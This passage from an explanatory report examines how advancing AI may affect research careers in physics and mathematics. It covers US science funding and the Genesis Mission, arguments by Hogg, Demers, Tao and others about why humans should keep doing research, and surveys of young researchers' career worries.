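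Von Hippel thinks it more plausible that physicists will keep their jobs and let AI do most of their work. This would happen unevenly, since some subfields might reward AI-written papers while others banned them. Wealthy enthusiasts could also pay for AI physicists outside universities. Von Hippel has written for one such enthusiast, whose foundation is trying to build an AI physicist. But patrons mostly support topics they have heard of, so these systems might produce a flood of papers on quantum gravity and few or none on less famous subjects.

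Jones's model assumes that a laboratory has a single budget to spend on whatever produces the most progress, whereas von Hippel describes separate budgets that are hard to combine. With a single budget, a laboratory will replace a person on any task where a machine does more per dollar.

One reply to von Hippel is that administrators may prefer paying for AI to hiring postdocs. A postdoc needs a salary, an office and perhaps a visa, while a university pays for AI by usage and can stop at any time. Because postdoc contracts are short, a department can also shrink without dismissing anyone, by not replacing the postdocs who leave.

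The reply is stronger for postdocs than for professors. Universities need professors to teach and to win grants, and many have tenure. Postdocs depend more on research grants, and Fleming and colleagues want grants to pay for heavy use of AI agents. That is a reasonable request, but if agencies agree without making the grants larger, AI use and postdoc salaries will compete for the same money.

Von Hippel concedes that politicians could use AI to justify cuts long before it reaches Witten's level. People who already want to cut research can commission an estimate to support the claim that AI makes researchers' jobs unnecessary, even if the estimate is poor. For young theorists, I find this the most worrying part of the argument, because it could happen even if AI doesn't improve.

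### What does the Genesis Mission pay for?

The Genesis Mission is a useful test of these arguments because it aims to make American science more productive with AI. In July 2026, the White House said the goal was to double the country's research output (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). If that meant twice as many projects, and AI took over 60% of the hours in each, the country would need only 80% as many researchers as it has now.

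The $5 billion covers contributions from more than 15 agencies, including datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so it is unclear how much will pay for researchers. One of them, the Department of Energy, had awarded $320 million for a shared platform of data, models and computing and offered another $294 million for research projects, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. Most of this came out of the department's regular budget, so much of it was not additional money for science.

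The Department of Energy's call for applications, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), offered small teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. Only a small fraction of these teams will advance to a second phase, and the others' funding will end. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) estimates second-phase awards at $6 million to $15 million over three years. Companies can join the teams, and the department expected them to receive up to 20% of a project's budget.

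These grants can pay for people, but the first phase is a poor basis for a career. At the average cost in high-energy physics, $750,000 supports about three people for nine months, which is shorter than a normal postdoc contract. Postdocs can't lead the projects, because the department requires the lead investigator to have a permanent or indefinitely renewable post.

The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that the Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications and selected 278, or fewer than 6%. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Quanta Magazine reports that one project will use AI to adjust the settings of Mu2e, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago that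 looks for muons turning into electrons.

The selected teams also get access to AI agents, models and supercomputers, and IFP says the department expects its industrial partners to contribute computing power and tokens. A group that gets free tokens doesn't have to give up a postdoc to pay for them. This helps small university groups too, if they are among the 6%. Fleming and colleagues expect large groups based at national laboratories to be best placed to use the platform.

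The wider budget matters more for jobs. For 2027, the administration proposed cutting the Department of Energy's Office of Science, the main US funder of the physical sciences, by 13% to $7.14 billion. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that most of the cuts would fall on research, and that the administration wanted $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology, including three supercomputers. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the administration also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion.

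The sources disagree about where the $1.2 billion for the supercomputers would come from, so it is unclear whether this is the choice of machines over people that von Hippel's critics might expect. Zhang says it was unspent money for hydrogen energy. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* says it had been reallocated from the Office of Science. The supercomputers would directly replace spending on research only if the money came from the Office of Science. The administration also gave other reasons for its cuts, such as ending work on climate change.

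Congress decides the final amounts, and the House's spending bill would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, slightly more than in 2026, and the new AI office nothing. According to a statement published by the AAU, an association of research universities that lobbies for science funding, the proposed cut to the Office of Science's main research programmes was $890 million, or 34%. At the average cost per person in high-energy physics, $890 million would pay for about 3,000 researchers and students.

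## Why pay people to do research that AI could do?

If AI could do all the work of research, the best reason to keep employing people would be that somebody has to understand the results, and people learn to understand a field by working in it. That is a good reason to keep some researchers in every field, but a much weaker reason to keep as many as there are now, and it doesn't justify slower progress in medicine or energy research.

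### Hogg's argument, premise by premise

David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, makes the fullest argument of this kind in physics. In *Why do we do astrophysics?* (Hogg, 2026), he assumes that language models will eventually analyse data as well as people do. That would affect much of his field, because large surveys now produce such clean data that a data scientist can sometimes analyse them as well as an astronomer.

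Hogg's most important premise is that nobody needs astrophysics results in a hurry, because the field has no "clinical value". He means that nothing practical depends on whether the results are right. If biologists are wrong about a protein, a drug based on their work will fail, but nobody's life changes if the universe is 13.79 billion years old rather than 13.77 billion. Hogg admits one exception, the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. He doesn't count spin-offs such as better cameras, because they don't depend on what astronomers conclude.

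He then argues that people are the ends of astrophysics and never merely its means, a rule he takes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. A professor should give a student a task because the student will benefit, not only because the task needs doing. Hogg is therefore uncomfortable when colleagues say a model does something "better than a graduate student". He thinks that in a science without clinical value, short-term results matter less than the people who produce them.

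Students also need to do original research to become astrophysicists. Taking courses, reading and repeating famous measurements aren't enough, because part of the skill is planning a measurement that nobody has made and explaining how it fits with earlier work.

The last premise is that astrophysicists rely on authors they can trust to answer for their work, because they have a duty to cite relevant papers but can't check them all. A wrong result in astrophysics can survive for years and lead to others, whereas in medicine, practical use would eventually expose many errors.

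Hogg also claims that hardly anyone does astrophysics to find out the answers. Anyone who can get a doctorate in the subject could earn far more elsewhere and pay several astrophysicists to find the answers sooner. Jim Simons did roughly this by running a hedge fund and giving money to science. People who choose the job must therefore want to do the work themselves. This may be true of researchers, but it gives nobody else a reason to pay them, since a taxpayer might want only the answers.

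### Two policies he rejects

Hogg calls the first policy "let-them-cook". Machines would choose the projects, carry them out and write the papers, while people read and discussed the results. He concedes that this would produce new knowledge efficiently and give the public most of what it enjoys about astronomy. But people would stop doing astrophysics, so after a while there would be no astrophysicists.

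Hogg doubts that people and machines could work side by side. A model might finish in minutes a project that takes a team months, which would make it about 100,000 times faster. With 10,000 copies running at once, the models could write papers about a billion times as fast as one person. The world's few thousand active astrophysicists couldn't read those papers, let alone check and cite them. Hogg says this calculation is probably wrong, since there may not be a billion good ideas a year. It also assumes somebody would pay to run all those copies. But even a hundredfold increase in papers would be more than the field could read.

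The second policy, "ban-and-punish", would forbid language models for all but menial tasks and penalise people who used them. Astrophysics could then carry on much as it did in 2019. Hogg objects that astronomers would have to police each other. Detection tools would improve, but AI-written work would get harder to detect, and he expects the policing to become impossible or take up much of astronomers' time. A ban would also violate academic freedom, which he thinks students and postdocs deserve as much as professors do. Finally, it would waste money, and Hogg regards research grants as gifts that scientists have a duty to spend efficiently.

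He admits that this duty is in tension with his other premises. If AI can make a measurement for a few dollars, using it is more efficient than funding a student, even if concern for people is a reason to fund the student. Efficiency and concern for people are compatible here only if the funder is paying for a trained person as well as a measurement.

Hogg believes there must be a middle way but hasn't found it. He likes a colleague's suggestion to treat a model like a colleague who isn't a co-author, who might help you find a paper but wouldn't write the introduction to yours. Another suggestion is that nobody should have to read something that took much less time to write than it takes to read. He also thinks researchers may have to publish every exchange they have with a model during a project.

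### When delay costs lives or money

Hogg's argument doesn't apply to medicine, and he accepts that there is "room for debate" about sciences with clinical value. Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and AI working alone would find it a year sooner than a team that was also training students. Choosing the team would mean 10,000 more deaths. The students could learn on a less urgent problem. Delaying a cheaper battery by a year would cost money and add to pollution. In these fields, the case for employing people has to be that they make the work faster or more reliable.

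Physics includes both kinds of research. Cosmology and quantum gravity resemble astrophysics, but many physicists work on materials, computer chips or fusion power. Companies also pay for results, and they employed 45% of physicists 10 to 14 years after the doctorate in the careers data described earlier. So even if Hogg is right, his argument applies to fewer than half of physicists' jobs.

### Would taxpayers fund research as education or culture?

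Some funders already pay for research partly as education. According to Hogg, the Max Planck Society in Germany explicitly supports astrophysics because the field trains a technical workforce. Most astrophysics PhDs go into fields such as technology, finance and engineering.

Paying people to do research as training for other jobs makes sense only while employers want the skills they learn. If AI can do an astronomer's data analysis, it can probably do much of a bank's as well, so demand for trained people could fall just when research needs fewer of them. Students would still need teachers, and 4gravitons' *Paying the Truthseekers* lists tuition and research grants as the two main sources of academics' pay. But a university could spend tuition on people who only teach.

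Hogg also compares astronomy to novels and poetry, which are worth having even though they are not useful. Governments pay for culture, but the US government spends much less on it than on physics. The National Endowment for the Arts, the main federal arts agency, had a budget of $207 million in 2024, about a sixth of what the Department of Energy spends on high-energy physics alone. Astronomy may be more popular than poetry, but by Hogg's own account the public would enjoy discoveries by machines almost as much as discoveries by people, which weakens the cultural case for paying people to do the research.

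None of these reasons clearly supports the present number of posts. Departures from US physics faculties equal only about 22% of a year's new PhDs, so most doctoral places need some justification beyond keeping those departments staffed. Kant's rule doesn't provide one, because it concerns how professors treat their students, and they can follow it however few students they have.

### What Demers expects to last

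Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, told Quanta Magazine that physicists need to work out what is enduring about the practice of physics, because AI doesn't change that. Her argument relies less on the field's lack of practical use. She is leading work on an AI policy statement that the American Physical Society expects to publish around spring 2027.

She sees the most agreement on responsibility. Physicists who sign a paper may not fully understand how a model works, but they need a way to validate its output. Otherwise, she said, "we're just adding noise to the system". She also considers attribution part of the scientific method, because physicists who lose track of where ideas came from will lose track of which ones are valid.

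Demers is more relaxed about losing particular skills. Some American doctoral programmes once required students to read German because important papers were in German. A new undergraduate in her group might have spent five months getting to a first meaningful plot. She thinks that, at best, AI will shorten that and leave students more time to learn which questions are interesting.

But she values some of the friction. As a graduate student she constantly had to ask people how things worked, which was humiliating but led to conversations that taught her a lot. She also doesn't let AI write her difficult emails, because she works out what to do by writing them. Her group has Genesis Mission money to test AI agents, but she has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT herself, so her view of the models comes from reading and from colleagues.

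Her standards describe what a physicist would still have to do in a field where AI is widely used. Meeting them could take many people if validation stays slow, or very few if AI learns to do most of the validation too.

### From finding proofs to explaining them

Mathematicians have proposed a more specific job for people. Terence Tao divides work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion, as Panidapu recounts in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*. AI can increasingly generate proofs, and proof checkers such as Lean can verify them. The proposed job is digestion, which means turning the proof into something that people understand and can use on other problems.

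In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao warned of problems that AI has solved but that nobody understands well enough to give a talk on and take questions. Mathematicians couldn't use such a proof, so it might not advance the field. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows how much work understanding an AI proof could take. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November. He posted four pages of text and a formal proof of 17 million lines. Reading the formal proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

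Mathematicians valued explanation long before AI. The mathematician Emily Riehl told Science Friday that people get almost as much acclaim for re-proving old theorems as for proving new ones. If a proof explains nothing deep, others look for one that does. The late William Thurston wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", which Bessis quotes at the start of *The fall of the theorem economy*. Ng (2026) builds on Thurston and Tao in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, proposing to redefine a mathematician as someone who works on human understanding of mathematics and to change how mathematicians get credit to match. Ng is a doctoral student in Bonn who opposes using LLMs at all.

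Max Weinreich, who also wants mathematicians to reject AI completely, thinks digestion is a poor substitute for research. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he argues that people come to understand a proof properly by writing it themselves, and says that checking a flood of machine-written papers sounds boring. He also points out that Tao's published digestion of the Jacobian counterexample was largely a report of ideas Tao had obtained from AI.

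This points to the main weakness of digestion as a career. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, asks in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) why an AI that is extremely good at proving theorems should remain unable to explain them, and there is no obvious answer. An AI can't understand a proof on a person's behalf, but people might come to understand it by reading the AI's explanation, as students do with a textbook, and most students aren't paid to read.

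Supporters of digestion therefore need to show why society should pay for a permanent group of experts. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) offers one reason. A proof checker will certify a correct proof even if the theorem differs slightly from the one mathematicians meant, so someone has to notice the difference, though this might take only a few people in each specialty. Its author fears that once proofs and checks are automatic, funders will conclude that they no longer need to pay for human comprehension. Daniel Litt, whose First Proof estimate appeared earlier, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) there was a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost".

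### What the two declarations ask for

Mathematicians have made two large public appeals about AI. One of them, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, came out on 2 June 2026, after a conference in the Netherlands and eight months of drafting by a working group. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and its *Signatories* page later listed 4,487 names.

The working group wants mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work and take full responsibility for what they publish. It wants results to appear in peer-reviewed journals, not only in press releases. It asks funders to support public laboratories independent of industry, and governments to regulate AI companies, protect authors' rights and pay for public computing. It doesn't ask for a ban. Several of the threats it lists, such as damage to hiring and funding, affect early-career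 mathematicians most, but it doesn't ask anyone to protect a particular number of jobs.

The second appeal was more urgent and less specific. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They included Tao, Peter Scholze and Martin Hairer, who had called mathematics "quite 'safe'" early in the year. Weinreich reports that about 8,000 people had signed by late September.

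The medallists argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that AI companies treat it as the goal. A famous problem used to be useful because solving it usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught. Mass-produced answers could end that process, especially when companies rush to announce them without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The medallists call on mathematicians, companies and society to deal with this urgently, but propose no rules. Tao regretted that there was no time for wider consultation.

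### The case that results matter more

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding partly a luxury. Mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand, and some accepted proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. Finding a ship's longitude was once a celebrated scientific problem, but satellites now do it for anyone and nobody misses the difficulty. Nguyen thinks it would itself be a discovery if famous problems turned out to be easy for machines.

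Nguyen's employer benefits from this view, but the argument is strong when people can use a result without knowing why it is true. An engineer can rely on a proven theorem as a sailor relies on a satellite. The argument is weaker for results like the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians already believed. Learning that it was true changed little, so more of the value lay in the ideas they hoped a proof would contain.

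The economist Joshua Gans was also sceptical. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), he compares the medallists' loss to the end of browsing in libraries, where readers often found something better on the next shelf. People treasured that way of making discoveries but stopped using it once they could find things online.

Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but didn't sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he objects to the suggestion that understanding is the right goal for everyone, since many mathematicians, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a way to do it. These mathematicians lose more from their careers if AI takes over the solving. Gowers does see value in trying to solve problems. At about 11 he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but the patterns he found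 later helped him understand polynomials. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he has also written that mathematicians urgently need good ways to explain the value of a large pool of human experts who may no longer find new proofs.

Doğan criticizes universities most sharply. For decades they have rewarded mathematicians for publishing papers, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. If departments keep counting papers, a postdoc who spends a year explaining one AI proof will probably lose the next job to somebody who used AI to write ten papers.

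As an alternative, Weinreich suggests letting anyone who can show an expert's understanding of a paper, even after publication, claim co-ownership of its ideas. Journals would set the standards for testing that understanding. Explaining a single paper in full can take a graduate course, so the system would create a lot of work for people, but universities and funders would still have to decide that it was worth paying for.

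## How worried are researchers about their careers?

Young mathematicians are very worried. In a survey in autumn 2026, 70% of those who answered said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. They weren't a random sample, so the true share could be well below 70%. The evidence about physicists and other scientists is mostly older, and much of it is about how they use AI or what AI might do to research, not what they expect to happen to their own jobs.

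### The survey of young mathematicians

Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought that Fields medallists and professors with secure jobs had dominated the debate about AI. In September 2026 they surveyed their department's graduate students and wrote an open letter to the department. They then wrote a second questionnaire for graduate students and postdocs anywhere. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), published at the end of October, presents the 268 responses.

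The online form was open from 17 September to 8 October. The three students asked people they knew at other universities to forward it, often to departmental mailing lists. It also spread by word of mouth and through group chats for conferences and workshops. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students and 15% were postdocs, and most worked in pure mathematics. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mainly in the United States, with some in Canada, India and Europe.

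The main career question was whether respondents' probability of continuing in academic mathematics after the doctorate or postdoc had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months". Of the 266 people who answered, 69.9% said it had decreased. The other percentages in the table come from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

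| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has your probability of staying in academic mathematics changed? | 69.9% decreased | 9% increased | 266 |
| Will AI make it harder or easier for you to get a tenure-track job? | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier | 262 |
| Has AI made you more or less motivated to do research? | 77% less | 10% more | 263 |
| If you use AI for research, do you enjoy it? | 55% no | 31% yes | 230 |

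The first question measures only the direction of the change, so somebody whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as somebody whose chance fell from 80% to 10%. Another question better shows how serious the doubts were. Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI, but fewer than one in ten had decided to do so.

About 76% of respondents also said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. By Romero's count, 86 of the 264 people who answered this question would be "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy".

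Respondents use AI anyway. Of the 227 people who listed their uses, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for errors and 54% to prove particular results. Only 13% had used it to generate complete proofs. Of the 181 people who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% spent their own money. Some wrote that they would prefer to use AI less or not at all, but were afraid of falling behind colleagues who used it.

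More than half of respondents would rather leave if proof digestion became the main creative task of mathematicians, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The questionnaire's examples of proof digestion included giving talks, writing surveys and contributing to textbooks.

That may seem odd, because DeepTech also reports that the respondents' main reasons for doing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. One written answer suggests an explanation, comparing an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can cross it safely, but if you have never climbed through the valley, you don't know why the bridge had to be there. For people who think this way, as Weinreich does, a job explaining other people's proofs (or a machine's) would leave out the part they value.

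### How far can the 70% be trusted?

Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it. Worried people had more reason to fill it in, which could have raised the result considerably. If only 55% of all young mathematicians had become less likely to stay, but they were about twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey would still show 70%. If the true share were 40%, they would have to be three and a half times as likely to respond, which is harder to believe but possible, since people passed the form on to their friends. The survey could also be biased in the other direction, because anyone who had already left mathematics was unlikely to see the form.

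Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check" and warn that their own opinions may have affected the questions and which groups they contacted.

When people responded matters too. The form opened nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, when many mathematicians were probably still shocked. Almost everyone responded before OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems on 6 October, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Opinion may have become gloomier since then, or people may have started to get used to the news.

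A reporter who talked to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia in the summer, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, was surprised that many of them were optimistic (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). These conversations took place before the Navier–Stokes announcement. The contrast with the survey could come from the timing, the people or how the reporter chose them.

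In late October, Mark Hagen, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, asked mathematicians what they thought about AI and where they stood in the research community and the economy, to find out how much their views depend on their circumstances (*Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen 2026). This could help separate the effect of AI from the effect of having an insecure job. But Hagen says the questionnaire isn't rigorous, and the answers are public, so a postdoc applying for jobs might not want to admit thinking about leaving.

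Even an accurate survey of intentions doesn't show how many people will leave. Many who consider quitting will stay, because leaving means finding another job and giving up years of specialised training. Others would have left even without AI. Nature Portfolio (2025) asked doctoral students from 107 countries why they had enrolled. Among the 568 studying in the United States, 50% of men and 39% of women named an academic career as a main motivation. A student who never expected to become a professor can become slightly less likely to do so without changing any plans.

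Researchers' intentions to stay in academia can also fall sharply for reasons unrelated to AI. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) found that after the disruption to US science funding in early 2025, the share of young biomedical scientists who expected to stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than six months earlier. The mathematicians weren't asked to explain their answers about staying, so some of the 70% may have been thinking partly about money or politics. The best test would be to ask the same mathematicians again in a few years, but that would be difficult because the survey was anonymous.

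### Fears about money and hiring

Respondents could also write comments, and Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of these, chosen at random. The comments are more useful for learning why people are worried than for counting how many share each worry.

Several people feared for their funding. One imagined an administrator choosing between buying a professor $2,000 of AI tokens and hiring a postdoc for $40,000 a year, and did not trust the administrator to choose well. Another thought universities and governments would use AI to justify hiring fewer tenure-track mathematicians. Von Hippel has the same fear about physics.

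Some new funding is available, but little of it is for jobs. DeepTech reports that in October the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $15 million programme for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing standards. If the whole sum went to postdocs instead, it would fund 75 two-year positions at $100,000 per person per year.

Other respondents worried more about how committees would choose between candidates. One wrote that if the criteria stayed the same, the job market could become "a big class struggle" between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who can't. Another expected employers to demand dozens of papers that their authors barely understood. A third pointed out that tenured professors had proved their expertise before AI, and asked how a future committee would recognise talent if AI could reproduce a candidate's papers.

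Avoiding AI doesn't remove worries about careers. One doctoral student who didn't use it had fewer publications than students who did, and suspected that people weren't truthful about how much they used it. Another critic of AI feared that colleagues would assume everyone was using it, so that even work done by hand would earn less credit.

Many of them wanted somebody with authority to make a decision. One complained that professors gave their personal opinions in public while departments, journals and funding agencies said little officially. More than half of the respondents thought their own department wasn't doing enough about AI, according to DeepTech. But the German Mathematical Society officially called for better conditions for young researchers in November. Any new hiring rules would take time to spread, and a postdoc applying this winter has to guess which rules a committee will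 use.

### Losing a problem to a machine

Mathematicians have always risked being "scooped", meaning that someone else publishes the result first. Respondents thought AI had made this much more likely. One research group had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI. A visiting graduate student heard about the work, then privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Another respondent had seen collaborators' papers lose their value when AI results on the same subject appeared.

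Researchers have reacted by becoming more secretive. Some no longer share unfinished work, and one wrote that it was now impossible to mention open problems or future directions in a paper. Another had avoided at least two projects out of concern that AI might solve a well-known conjecture after two months of work on it. Releasing partial results has also become risky, because someone may use AI to finish the problem before a journal accepts the first paper. This threatens early-career researchers, who depend on publications to get their next job.

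Others worried that the job might no longer be worth having. Several professors had asked one respondent to check AI-generated proofs, which felt like a demotion from collaborator to "machine checker". Another had spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter proof. One person was working faster than ever, on several projects at once, but had become much more pessimistic because AI might soon be better at formulating problems too.

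The backup plans were mostly vague. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety, and another wondered about studying something more applied. A third planned to ignore the issue for now but be ready to change careers later. A few thought the danger that AI might pose to humanity was a more important worry than mathematics, and one felt like a dinosaur worrying that the shadow of an incoming meteor would spoil a trip to the beach.

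### The more hopeful answers

Other respondents were more positive. Some said they could understand papers much faster because they no longer had to wait to meet their adviser whenever they had a question. Others said AI had found errors in their writing or given them a way to start on difficult problems. One reported getting significantly faster and stronger results.

A few thought AI might improve the profession. If anyone can produce papers with a machine, universities may stop rewarding people for producing so many, and one respondent was relieved at the prospect. Several hoped that teaching and clear explanation would count for more in hiring. Another found it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would fall or that it would rise because more would be needed to keep up with AI. An applied mathematician was comfortable betting that AI wouldn't replace people who could combine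 knowledge from several fields.

Some of the calmest answers came from people who cared less about making discoveries themselves. One had never seen advancing the frontier as the main point and "just wanted to know" the answers. Another didn't expect to get a job devoted to understanding mathematics, with or without AI, and couldn't see why a beautiful subject would become less beautiful because a machine was better at it. That attitude may make AI easier to accept, but it doesn't solve the problem of earning a living.

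Respondents disagreed about what AI could do as well as about what it would mean for them. Some thought it was bad at research, and one called it "deeply incompetent" at original work. After the results of 2026, that view is no longer a good reason to feel secure.

### Are physicists as worried?

The largest consultation with physicists was a survey that IOP, the physics society of the UK and Ireland, ran in September and October 2024. It received 700 complete responses, about 40% from academics and 30% from people working in the private sector. Seventy-five percent of respondents said AI offered potential benefits to physics research and innovation, and 69% said its use carried some concerns. Their answers varied little with career stage.

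Their main concerns were inaccuracy, misuse and results that others can't reproduce. In the written comments, many also feared that physicists would lose their understanding of the physics. They worried little about researchers leaving universities for industry, which surprised IOP because so many physics graduates go into information technology.

These results are weak evidence about careers. A physicist could see both benefits and risks for research and still not know whether to expect a job. 43% of the respondents were senior, and IOP defined AI broadly enough to include older machine-learning methods that physicists have used for decades. The survey also predates agents that can do most of a theorist's calculations, so physicists might answer quite differently now.

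Large international surveys have similar limits, and the two that IOP compares with its own results don't show whether postdocs expect to find permanent jobs. In Nature's 2023 survey of more than 1,600 researchers, respondents saw the main benefits of generative AI in productivity, coding and writing, and the main problems in misinformation and research integrity. In a 2025 survey of 4,946 researchers by the publisher Wiley, respondents mostly used it to prepare manuscripts, collect and process data, and review the literature.

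In 2025, the Harbingers project, which has followed early-career researchers for years, interviewed more than 60 of them in six countries and many subjects. *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) concludes that they saw AI as a "double-edged sword", with huge potential and significant challenges. None of the 50 or so questions was directly about job security, but people brought it up when they discussed AI. Remarks that people volunteer are less likely to reflect a leading question. Someone who was worried might not have mentioned it, though, so the interviews can't show how common the worry was.

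The project team also used an AI tool, Google's NotebookLM, for the first analysis of the interviews. The interviewers found its report highly plausible, but thought it was less good at identifying unusual cases and differences between people. A theorist and a laboratory biologist, for example, could have very different career prospects, and a summary of common themes would hide this.

A survey at MIT in November 2025 did ask about career choices. The Tech's *LLM survey results* (2025) covers more than 1,000 people, including 248 graduate students and postdocs, and describes AI as having "moderately impacted" choices of career, major, classes and extracurricular activities. This sounds much milder than the mathematicians' answers ten months later. But the MIT survey asked a different question, and its respondents were mostly undergraduates and came from across the university, so the two surveys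 can't show how much opinion changed in between.

The available figures on young physicists cover their use of AI. For example, 40% of new PhDs routinely used it at work. Among these users, people in potentially permanent jobs had a median of four regular uses and postdocs had three, according to AIP. Using AI does not necessarily mean being enthusiastic about it. Most of the mathematicians also used AI for their research, and more than half of those who did disliked it.

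The mathematicians' 70% probably doesn't apply to physicists as a group. AI has made less progress on open problems in physics, many physicists work with instruments, and most end up outside universities. Doctoral students in mathematical physics and other very formal parts of theory are the closest match. They do much the same work as the mathematicians, compete for similarly scarce jobs and have about as much reason to worry. Students who build detectors have less reason to worry about AI, but no less reason to worry about budget cuts.

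## Have scientists' careers already changed because of AI?

AI companies have hired some researchers away from universities, but nobody has shown that AI has reduced the number of research jobs. The largest recent changes for young scientists in the United States have come from funding cuts and tighter visa rules. Outside science, young people are finding it harder to start a career in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and AI is probably part of the reason.

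### Funding and visas

In early 2025, the US government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in research grants, which affected about 3,800 projects. More than 1,400 international students and scholars lost their visas or immigration status. Azoulay and colleagues were already studying how biomedical laboratories are managed and could contact 13,240 doctoral students and postdocs. In March they sent this group a short questionnaire, and 916 completed it.

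| Share of respondents | Six months earlier | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied with, or neutral about, having done a PhD | 92% | 76% |

The first column relies on memory, because respondents gave both answers on the same day. Someone upset by the news might remember the previous autumn as happier than it was. The team found no sign of this bias among 262 people who had answered the satisfaction question in interviews before the end of 2024. The team had no earlier answers about staying in academia to check.

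Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted responded, so worried scientists could be overrepresented, as in the mathematicians' survey. Respondents resembled non-respondents in career stage and in where they had studied, but a larger share of them were women.

The questionnaire didn't mention AI, which also improved during those six months. But Raffaella Sadun, one of the economists, said that postdocs had started talking about funding and policy in the interviews, which is why the team ran the survey (Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026)). The share planning to stay in the country also fell by about 31 percentage points among people with foreign undergraduate degrees and 16 points among those with American ones. Visa rules could easily produce that difference, while AI probably wouldn't. (Physics Today's account gives these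 two numbers the other way round, but they would then average about 25 points, not the reported 21.)

Sadun also pointed out that people don't always do what they say they will. AIP's survey of new physics PhDs avoids this problem by counting people who have actually left. Among non-citizens in the class of 2024–25, 29% had gone abroad by the following winter, up from 16% in the previous class, which Mulvey describes as the largest one-year rise in 30 years. Among US citizens, the share rose from 5% to 9% to almost 12% over three classes.

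AIP didn't ask graduates why they left. Mulvey is certain that funding and visa policies influenced the rise among non-citizens. Those policies explain less of the rise among citizens, because more than half of it came in the class of 2023–24, which graduated before the new administration took office. AI is a poor explanation for either group, because it affects physics jobs in other countries too.

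### Fewer people starting physics doctorates

In autumn 2025, physics departments that award PhDs enrolled 270 fewer first-year graduate students than the year before, a fall of 8%. Apart from the pandemic, this was the largest drop since 1994, according to *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions* (Mulvey and Owens, 2026). International enrolments fell by 11% and domestic ones by 5%. Feder reports that initial analysis suggests a further fall of 13–18% in autumn 2026. If so, the 2026 class is 20–25% smaller than the 2024 class.

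In 2025, 30% of physics graduate programmes planned to admit fewer students, and more than half of those cited lost or uncertain federal funding among the reasons (AIP's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025)). About 40% cited limits set by their university. Other departments lost students who had accepted a place but couldn't get a visa in time. The University of Washington's astronomy department took no new graduate students for 2026–27 because it couldn't predict its grants (KNKX, 2025).

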